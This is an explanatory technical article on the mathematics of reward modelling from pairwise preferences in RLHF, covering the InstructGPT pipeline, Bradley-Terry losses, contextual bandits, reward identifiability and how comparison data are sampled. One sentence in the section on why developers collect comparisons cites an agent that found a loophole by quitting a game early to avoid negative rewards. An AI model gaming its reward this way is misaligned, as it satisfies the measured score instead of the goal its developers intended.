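# Formal settings for reward modelling from pairwise preferences over prompts and responses

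## How comparisons of responses become a reward model

Developers use reward modelling from pairwise preferences to train a language model when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A person, or an AI system standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each prompt x and response y a number, so that the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

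### The training pipeline

The usual reference case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began by observing that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. They addressed this in three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

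The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that about 40 contractors wrote for roughly 13,000 prompts. Most prompts in the project came from users of OpenAI's API, and the contractors wrote the rest. Next, the fine-tuned model and related models generated four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same training batch.

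Developers make the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score. In the standard version, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network reads the prompt and the response together, and a linear layer turns its internal state at the last word into the score.

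In the last stage there are no human labels. A policy π, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It generates a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. The fine-tuned model stays on as the reference policy π_ref, and the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from it:

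maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],  with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x)

Here ρ is the distribution from which prompts come, and β sets the strength of the penalty, whose average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same term when training models to summarise Reddit posts, both to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was fitted. Nobody can compute the objective exactly because there are far too many possible prompts and responses, so training uses estimates from samples, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

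The results made the method standard. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems also supply some of the preference labels, though the leading developers do not publish how many. The reward-model step has changed much less since then than the rest of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built by adding a linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter language model and training it for one pass over human comparisons.

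### Why developers collect comparisons

Writing the reward function by hand, instead of learning it from comparisons, goes badly for most tasks of interest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which a trained agent found a loophole, such as quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. Learning from demonstrations avoids that problem, but a system that imitates people struggles to outperform them, and some behaviour is hard to demonstrate at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to perform it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements on pairs of short video clips.

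Ratings are a more serious competitor because a score out of five seems to carry more information than a bare choice, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because a harsh marker and a generous one can still pick the same winner. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's was modestly higher with comparisons (0.78 to 0.92 across annotators) than with ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

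AI judges show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on which response was better 88% of the time when they compared responses directly, and 75% when they scored them separately. But that advantage depends on the criterion, because separate scores for overall quality were much more reliable than separate scores on the paper's own two criteria.

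Each comparison conveys little information, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, and it is purely relative, so the winner may be a wrong answer that is less wrong than the loser. It is also not settled that comparisons give better reward models. Some developers fit the reward model directly to ratings, by regression. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added preference labels to a public dataset of ratings because evidence in favour of either approach was lacking, and no public dataset had both kinds of label for the same responses. The case for comparisons therefore rests mainly on how people and AI judges behave when labelling, and less on evidence that the resulting models are better.

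### States, actions and returns

The formal language for all this comes from reinforcement learning, whose basic object is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- a distribution ρ from which the first state comes;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) for each state and action;
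- a horizon H, the number of steps before the process ends.

"Markov" means that the transition to the next state depends only on the current state and action. Lambert illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, the room's physics determines the transitions, and the reward is high when the room is near its target temperature.

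In this general setting a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_H, a_H), with probability

P(τ) = ρ(s_1) π(a_1 | s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) π(a_2 | s_2) ⋯ π(a_H | s_H)

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, R(τ) = r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H). The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return over the trajectories it produces. Many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With a finite horizon, γ can equal 1.

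Now set H = 1. A state arrives, the policy takes one action, a reward follows and the process stops. The transitions drop out, the trajectory shrinks to one state and one action, and the return is a single reward. This special case is the contextual bandit. With the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action, the value of a policy becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ],  with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x)

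which is the objective of the pipeline's last stage without the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own training setup as a bandit environment. The description fits as long as a response has no influence on which prompt comes next.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The link between a reward and a label has to be probabilistic, because people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time and favoured the same response in 68% of them. If every pair had the same preference probability p, and the two sessions were independent, the rate of agreement would be p² + (1 − p)², so 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. But the pairs were not all alike. Participants repeated their choice in 74% of the cases where they had first called one response much better, and in only 59% where they had called it slightly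 better. A model should therefore let the preference probability rise with the gap in quality between the responses.

The Bradley–Terry model does this in the simplest way available. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strengths, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance of winning is one's own strength divided by the sum of the two. For responses, take the strength to be the exponential of the reward:

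P(y0 beats y1 | x) = exp(r(x, y0)) / [ exp(r(x, y0)) + exp(r(x, y1)) ]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y0)) gives the form that most papers use,

P(y0 beats y1 | x) = σ( r(x, y0) − r(x, y1) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and σ is the logistic function. Suppose y0 has reward 2 and y1 has reward 1. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the preference probability is 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88 and a gap of 3 would give 0.95, while equal rewards give one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

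The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every prediction for that prompt unchanged. Developers can therefore set the zero point anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

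To fit the reward model, developers choose the r that makes the observed labels most probable. For n comparisons, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each, this means minimising the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where the sum runs over the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a compact description of the task: logistic regression on reward differences. A reader checking a paper's formula should look at the sign, since Stiennon and colleagues print the loss without the minus, and minimising that version would teach the model to prefer the losers.

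In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 for a label in favour of y0 and 1.31 for a label in favour of y1. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. A label for y0 therefore raises the gap with a slope of size 0.27, and a label for y1 lowers it with a slope of size 0.73. Across many labels, these effects cancel when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. If 100 people compare the two responses and 73 choose y0, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27) = 0.99, close to the assumed gap of 1.

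Even at that point the average loss on this pair is 0.58, and the best possible guess about a single label is right 73% of the time. A reported accuracy well below 100% therefore doesn't imply a poor reward model. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the contractors they learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%, but the contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

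All of this assumes that a single score per response can account for the labels, which is false when, for example, response A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What a formal setting must state

The loss is easy to write down without saying where the prompts and responses came from, or what anyone will do with the fitted reward. A theorem about reward modelling needs those facts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, provide them for the one-step case, and their choices make a useful template. A formal setting must state:

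1. The state and the action. Zhu and colleagues take the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.
2. How the pairs are sampled. A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution ρ, and two responses then come from a joint distribution μ(y0, y1 | x). The data are complete before learning starts.
3. How the labels arise. The label follows the Bradley–Terry model under a true reward r⋆, which is a weighted sum of known numerical features of the prompt and response. The weights are unknown.
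4. By what measure the result is judged. Zhu and colleagues use suboptimality, the true reward lost by following the learned policy π̂ in place of the best policy π⋆:

SubOpt(π̂) = E[ r⋆(x, π⋆(x)) − r⋆(x, π̂(x)) ],  with x drawn from ρ

Here π(x) is the one response that a deterministic policy gives to x. Papers are most likely to be unclear about the choice of measure. One could instead measure how well the reward model predicts new labels, or how close r is to r⋆ on the compared responses, and both are closer to what the loss optimises. But developers then use the reward model to train a policy, and a guarantee about predicting labels does not by itself give a guarantee about that policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch between how the reward is fitted and how it is used can produce suboptimal policies.

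## Treating prompts as states and whole responses as actions

In the one-step setting, a whole response counts as a single action, even if it is 500 words long. Zhu and colleagues justify this by how contractors produced the labels for InstructGPT: they ranked responses on the basis of the current prompt alone. After fitting a reward r̂ to the comparisons, the learner follows the greedy policy, which gives each prompt the response with the highest fitted reward:

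π̂(x) = argmax over y of r̂(x, y)

This is the policy whose suboptimality they measure.

Zhu and colleagues use a linear reward in their proofs, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features, such as the internal state of a language model just before its last layer, and θ is a list of weights. Developers usually train the whole network, not just θ, and the one-step setting does not require a linear reward.

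### From dueling bandits to language models

In a bandit problem, the learner tries an option and sees only that option's payoff. In the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context that the learner observes before choosing. In one of its examples, web search, the context is a query and its user, the actions are candidate rankings of documents, and the user's behaviour shows which of two rankings did better. The paper assumes no reward function, only a probability of winning for each pair of actions. Other papers do assume a reward. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) treats prompts as contexts and responses as actions, with a linear reward and Bradley–Terry labels.

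Machine translation researchers arrived at the same structure because they needed to treat a whole sentence as one choice. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) assumed that source sentences come from a fixed, unknown distribution. The system outputs one complete translation and receives one score for it, without seeing a correct translation. They simulated the user with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. When they adapted a system to news commentary, this feedback raised BLEU from 0.258 to 0.271. A dueling version, which learned from comparing two translations of the same sentence, reached 0.273, and a system trained on reference translations from the new domain reached 0.285.

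Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the approach to neural networks and included an objective for pairwise preferences, still with simulated feedback. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used human judgements instead. They had 14 people compare 400 pairs of translations and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the choices. They also fitted a reward model to five-point ratings, which worked better once they had standardised each rater's scores, and trained the translation system on estimated rewards. This is the RLHF pipeline on a small scale. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, finds no marked algorithmic difference between the two lines of work.

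The yardstick did change along the way. Work on dueling bandits usually measures regret, which Li and colleagues define over T rounds as

Regret(T) = Σ [ r⋆(x_t, y⋆_t) − ½( r⋆(x_t, y0_t) + r⋆(x_t, y1_t) ) ]

where y⋆_t is the best response to the prompt of round t, and y0_t and y1_t are the two responses that the learner chose to compare. Regret counts every mediocre response that the learner shows to a user while it is still learning. Suboptimality counts only the final policy. The difference matters when judging a paper, because a regret bound assumes that the learner chooses the pairs. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out, learning from human preferences typically starts from a fixed batch of labelled pairs, and a regret bound does not carry over to that case.

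### What the setting assumes

The one-step setting requires that a response not influence the next prompt. The prompt distribution ρ is therefore the same for every policy, whereas in general reinforcement learning the distribution of states depends on the policy. Ouyang and colleagues met this requirement during training by drawing each prompt at random.

Conversations break the assumption, since what a user writes next depends on what the model has just written. Developers often fit dialogue into the one-step setting by treating the whole transcript so far as the prompt. The Anthropic dataset used in *Direct Preference Optimization*, for instance, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two alternative responses. The labels are usable as judgements about those transcripts, but another model wrote the assistant's earlier turns. The newly trained policy will write different ones, so the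 transcripts that arise when it is used do not follow ρ. A clarifying question is also hard to score in this setting, because its benefit comes a turn later and the label reflects it only if the labeller anticipates it. Formalisations with one action per turn can represent that benefit directly.

The setting also requires that the prompt and response determine the reward, since r takes only x and y as inputs. Ouyang and colleagues describe two ways this fails. Their contractors had not written the users' prompts and could only guess what each user intended. The harm a response does also depends on how it is used. Toxic text is bad in a customer chatbot but may help train a toxicity detector. Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark "potentially harmful" outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

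Suppose that half of the people who send a certain prompt want toxic examples for a detector and half do not. The reward for a toxic response is 2 higher than for a polite refusal in the first group and 2 lower in the second. Labels that reflect each person's own purpose then favour the toxic response with probability 0.88 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. The average is one half, so the fitted reward gap is 0, which is wrong for both groups. More labels of the same kind do not help. The remedy is to include the missing information in x, as Dudík and colleagues do when they let the context describe the web user as well as the query.

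Finally, one number per response has to be enough to represent preferences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explicitly assume that every response to a prompt has a definite utility and that the randomness in the labels comes from the annotators. Dudík and colleagues note that a population can have intransitive preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive, so the assumption can fail even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

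The alternative is to drop the reward and work directly with the preference probabilities. Dudík and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that has at least an even chance of beating every other policy. Such a policy always exists, and in the example it gives each of the three responses with probability one third. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to language models, and requires only that the chance of y0 beating y1 and the chance of y1 beating y0 add up to 1. This is a much weaker assumption than the existence of a reward, but it gives developers no score for an individual response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, the result of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward depends on how the responses were sampled.

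### What comparisons within a prompt can identify

Even when all of these assumptions hold, comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an additive function of the prompt. For any function b(x), the reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x) gives the same preference probabilities as r, because b(x) cancels from every reward difference. Conversely, if r and r′ give the same probabilities for all pairs, they give the same reward differences, because σ is strictly increasing. For a fixed response y° and any other response y, r′(x, y) − r(x, y) then equals r′(x, y°) − r(x, y°), which depends only on x. This converse requires comparisons that link all of the prompt's responses, directly or through a chain. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, and nothing else restricts r, each group has its own free constant.

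Suppose a tax question and a request for a poem each have two responses. The true rewards are 2 and 0 for the tax answers, and 12 and 10 for the poems. Both gaps are 2, so people prefer the better response with probability 0.88 in each case. A reward model that gives 2 and 0 to both pairs fits the labels exactly as well as the true rewards do, so nobody can tell from the labels that both poems are far better than both tax answers. The translation study with human raters had the same limitation, because a rater who had no preference could not indicate whether both translations were good or both were bad.

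In practice, something other than the labels sets the offset between prompts. In a linear reward model, the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels out of every difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Without regularisation, that weight keeps its initial value. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

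The number of free constants depends on the reward's inputs, which are worth checking in any paper that uses the term "contextual bandit". In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) study a mushroom-picking task in which the context is the set of mushrooms on offer and the reward depends only on the mushroom. Because the same mushroom can appear in several contexts, comparisons from different contexts constrain the same reward values, and only one constant remains free for the whole problem.

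### Which uses of the reward the constant affects

The missing constant does no harm to the policy. Adding b(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the highest-scoring response in place, so the greedy policy does not change. Nor does the policy trained with a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the exact optimum of the penalised objective as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

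where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), and the factor cancels. If β = 2 and the reference policy gives each of the two tax answers probability one half, the optimal policy gives the better answer with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. For the poems it is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), which is again 0.73.

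Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough. This is correct for the greedy policy and for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But the KL-penalised policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so doubling all the rewards would raise the probability of the better tax answer from 0.73 to 0.88.

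The constant also cancels when comparing the values of policies, since adding b(x) raises every policy's J(π) by the same amount, the average of b(x) over ρ. This requires ρ to be the same for every policy. Suppose instead that an earlier response could steer the user towards either the tax question or the poem request. With the better response in each case, reaching the poem request would be worth 10 points more, and within-prompt comparisons contain no information about this difference. So the assumption that responses do not influence later prompts also makes it safe to ignore b(x).

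Comparing scores from different prompts is unsafe. A rule that blocks every response scoring below 5 would block both tax answers and show both poems under the true rewards, but would block all four responses under the equally well-fitting scores of 2 and 0 for each prompt. Filtering training data by a single cutoff has the same problem, as does using average scores to find the topics on which a model does badly. Comparing two policies by their average scores on the same prompts is fine.

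Combining several reward models can also go wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) considers ensembles that score a response by the minimum or median across models, and observes that these scores become meaningless if each model has its own constant for the prompt. If one of two models scores every response to a prompt 10 points too high, the minimum will almost always come from the other model, so the ensemble amounts to a single model for that prompt. With the mean, the constants do not affect the order of the responses, because they shift every response's score by the same amount.

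### Normalising the reward

Developers remove the ambiguity by convention. The simplest convention is to shift the scores for all prompts by the same amount, as Ouyang and colleagues do, which leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. A stricter one sets the average score to 0 for each prompt separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* attributes this convention to earlier work, which used it to reduce variance. The method in that paper trains the policy π directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It implies a third convention, that the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) under the reference policy π_ref equals 1 for every prompt. The reward then equals β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ).

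Suppose that a fitted model happens to return the true rewards, and that the reference policy gives both responses to each prompt equal probability. With β = 2, the conventions produce these scores:

| Convention | Tax answers | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 2, 0 | 12, 10 |
| One shift for all prompts, average score 0 | −4, −6 | 6, 4 |
| One shift per prompt, average score 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
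| One shift per prompt, average of exp(r/β) equal to 1 | 0.76, −1.24 | 0.76, −1.24 |

*Helping or Herding?* builds a convention into training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. In the example, this leads to scores of 1 and −1 for both prompts. The penalty makes scores from different reward models comparable, so taking the minimum across them is meaningful. The scores still don't compare the quality of responses across prompts, because the good poems now receive the same pair of scores as the poor tax answers.

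Zhu and colleagues require the weights θ to sum to zero, so that the data determine θ uniquely. This works with a single prompt and a separate weight for each response, but it may not with several prompts. If each of the four responses in the example has its own weight, both (−4, −6, 6, 4) and (1, −1, 1, −1) satisfy the condition and fit the labels equally well, because there are two free constants, one for each prompt, and only one constraint. Readers who see such a condition in a paper should check whether it fixes one constant per prompt or one in total.

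The constants do not change the optimal policy, but large ones can make training noisier by adding variance to the estimated gradient. Several reinforcement learning algorithms remove them as a side effect. RLOO, one of the methods that Cai reviews, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others, which cancels any b(x).

### Comparing responses to different prompts

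More informative labels would settle the offsets. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that nothing in their analysis requires the compared responses to share a prompt. The model becomes

P( (x0, y0) beats (x1, y1) ) = σ( r(x0, y0) − r(x1, y1) )

and the difference b(x0) − b(x1) no longer cancels. In the example, a labeller would compare the better tax answer, with reward 2, to the worse poem, with reward 10. The true model predicts that the poem wins with probability 0.9997, whereas the model that gives 2 and 0 to both pairs predicts 0.12. A few labels are enough to rule the second model out. Once such comparisons link all the prompts, a single constant remains for the whole reward function. They measure large offsets badly, though. At a gap of 8 the poem practically always wins, as it would at a gap of 12. The theory of Sun and colleagues accordingly recommends comparing responses whose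 rewards are fairly close.

Sun and colleagues favour cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, which is that the labels are more accurate. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the reward gap is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, labellers choose the response with the higher reward about 67% of the time, compared with 78% if the standard deviation is 2. Pairs from different prompts have larger gaps on average, because prompts also differ in how good their typical response is. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of reward distributions, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels.

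They tested this with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, using 40,000 labelled pairs in the main comparison. They judged each reward model by the quality of the response it selected out of 500. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was greatest when each same-prompt pair was the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and smaller when it was the best and the worst. The gaps between responses in randomly drawn pairs were close to those in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference datasets contain many uninformative comparisons.

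The experiment supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, selecting the best of 500 responses to one prompt depends only on differences between those responses, so the gain came from estimating such differences better, not from learning the offsets between prompts. Second, an existing reward model supplied all the labels. It scores every response on one scale, so it can always compare a tax answer with a poem. If its developers fitted it to same-prompt comparisons, its own offsets between prompts are arbitrary.

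Human labellers would need a common scale for all prompts, which is a stronger assumption than one number per response within each prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) considers a common scale plausible for prompts that differ by a word and mean the same thing. It warns, however, that the reward may vary so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns on one does not transfer to another. A policy that only chooses among responses to a given prompt does not need the offsets. They matter to a developer who wants a single cutoff for all prompts, who first has to find out whether people can consistently compare responses to different prompts, such as a tax answer and a poem.

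## Stating how prompts and response pairs are sampled

To build a comparison dataset, researchers sample each prompt x from a distribution ρ and then sample two responses from μ(y0, y1 | x). Papers often describe these steps only briefly, although a guarantee about the learned policy can hold under one choice of ρ and μ and fail under another.

### The prompt distribution

Zhu and colleagues draw the prompts in the dataset from ρ and also average suboptimality over ρ. Their guarantee therefore covers a policy whose users send the same mix of prompts as the dataset contains. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) draw the prompts and responses in the data from a separate distribution and use ρ only for the prompts on which they judge the policy.

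The difference matters when a policy is better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a dataset consists of 90% factual questions and 10% requests for stories, and the learned policy loses 0.1 in reward on an average question and 1.0 on an average story. Its suboptimality is 0.19 on the dataset's prompts, but 0.55 in actual use if half of the users want stories.

In practice ρ is a finite list of prompts. If a paper treats this list as the whole population, its guarantee covers only those prompts. A paper can instead treat the list as a sample from a wider distribution, and the guarantee then extends to new prompts only if the list is long and varied enough.

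For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out models, and excluded those from customers using the API in production. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per user. These rules stop one heavy user from dominating the data, but they also give less weight to the most common requests. The prompts for the reward model included some written by contractors, while those for reinforcement learning came only from the API.

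Public datasets can be further from real use. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the API prompts, and open-ended generation and brainstorming about 57%, whereas public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, the resulting models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. The example answers also differed, so the prompts explain only part of this result.

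A mismatch in prompts does less damage when the reward model can apply what it learns from some prompts to others. A linear reward uses the same weights for every prompt, so comparisons of answers to questions also help score stories, provided the same features matter in both. If each prompt-response pair had its own independent reward, the developers would learn nothing about prompts missing from the data.

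### The pair distribution

Papers use three main forms of μ:

- two independent draws from one policy, μ(y0, y1 | x) = π(y0 | x) π(y1 | x);
- one draw from each of two policies, μ(y0, y1 | x) = π_0(y0 | x) π_1(y1 | x);
- an arbitrary joint distribution, in which the second response may depend on the first.

When both responses are drawn from a single policy π, two different responses A and B are paired with probability 2π(A | x)π(B | x). If each has probability 1%, they are paired about once in 5,000 draws for that prompt. Responses that the current model rarely gives are therefore almost never compared with each other, even if later training will make them common. Some theorems nevertheless require sampling from a single policy. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, assumes that the pairs came from the initial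 model. This assumption excludes public datasets whose responses came from other models.

When developers compare a new model with an older one, the two responses in a pair are drawn from different policies. Zhu and colleagues use this form when they extend their analysis to trajectories. The labeller still decides which response wins, so this differs from using one generator for winning responses and another for losing ones. Developers often mix the forms in practice. For example, most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from the supervised models, and some used responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

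Zhu et al. and Rashidinejad and Tian both make the most general choice, which is to let prompts and responses follow an arbitrary joint distribution. The second response can then be an edited version of the first, or the pair can be the best and worst of ten candidates. But the distribution could also put all its probability on one uninformative pair, so theorems that allow any joint distribution need a separate condition on how well the data cover good responses.

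A proof may make little use of the stated distribution. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues for the fitted weights takes the compared pairs as given, so it holds for any list of prompts and pairs, as long as the labels are drawn independently from the Bradley–Terry model. The choice of μ then affects only how useful the bound is.

### Independence, and rankings split into pairs

Many theorems also assume that the n comparisons are independent draws from the same distribution, so that errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists independent prompts among the simplifications that turn the general reinforcement learning problem into a contextual bandit.

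Real data depart from independent sampling because one user sends many similar prompts and one contractor labels many pairs. To account for the similar prompts when testing their models, Ouyang and colleagues never divided one user's prompts between training and test data. A larger departure came from splitting each contractor's ranking into all its pairs, which puts every response in several comparisons.

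The usual model for a whole ranking is the Plackett–Luce model. The labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), then picks the best of the remaining ones in the same way, and so on. For a ranking from y_1 (best) to y_K (worst), this gives

P(y_1, …, y_K | x) = Π exp(r(x, y_k)) / [ exp(r(x, y_k)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K)) ]

where the product runs over k from 1 to K. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and for larger K each pair taken by itself still follows Bradley–Terry. The pairs are not independent, though. Take three equally good responses. Three independent comparisons would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time. A ranking never does.

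Suppose all K responses are equally good and each has its own reward, so the effect of this dependence can be calculated. In the split loss, a response's score moves up or down in proportion to its wins minus its losses. That difference would have variance K − 1 if the response's K − 1 comparisons were independent, but in a random ranking its variance is (K² − 1)/3, which is (K + 1)/3 times as large. A ranking of four responses therefore gives as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons instead of 6, and a ranking of nine as much as 10.8 instead of 36. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts yielded between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

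Putting all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch, which fixed the overfitting in InstructGPT, stops each response from contributing to K − 1 separate updates in a single pass. It does not remove the dependence between the pairs or add information to the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues compared the split loss with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and proved that both estimates converge to the true weights. The full likelihood has lower variance when the dataset is large. Their error bound for a finite dataset is worse for the full likelihood because it grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had smaller errors at K = 4 and, by a wider margin, at K = 9. Similarly, when the responses are equally good, the split loss has 6% higher variance than the full likelihood at K = 4 and 14% higher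 variance at K = 9.

This drawback is modest, and the split version has the advantage of requiring only that each pair follow the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the full likelihood requires the whole ranking to follow Plackett–Luce. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) likewise finds that splitting performs about as well as the full likelihood when the rankings are complete.

According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), using every pairwise comparison implied by a partial ranking can leave an error that remains even with infinite data. For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and labellers name only the worst response. Each answer yields two comparisons, both lost by the response named. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A then wins 82% of its recorded comparisons with B, although people who compared the two directly would choose A 73%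 of the time. The fitted gaps converge to 1.52 between A and B and 1.05 between B and C, when both should be 1. Asking for the best response instead avoids this bias.

A developer who needs independent comparisons can split each ranking into pairs so that no response appears twice, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does. These pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, but a ranking of nine responses gives only four pairs.

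### Which pairs are linked

How the comparisons link the responses matters more than how many comparisons there are. Suppose one prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and labellers compare only A with B and C with D. Rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 2 would fit the labels just as well as the true ones, because the gap within each pair is still 1. A greedy policy based on those rewards would choose C, whose true reward is 2 lower than A's. More labels on the same two pairs would not help, but also comparing B with C would fix the order of all four.

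The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a node and each compared pair is an edge. The sum-to-zero condition of Zhu and colleagues determines all four rewards only when this graph is connected.

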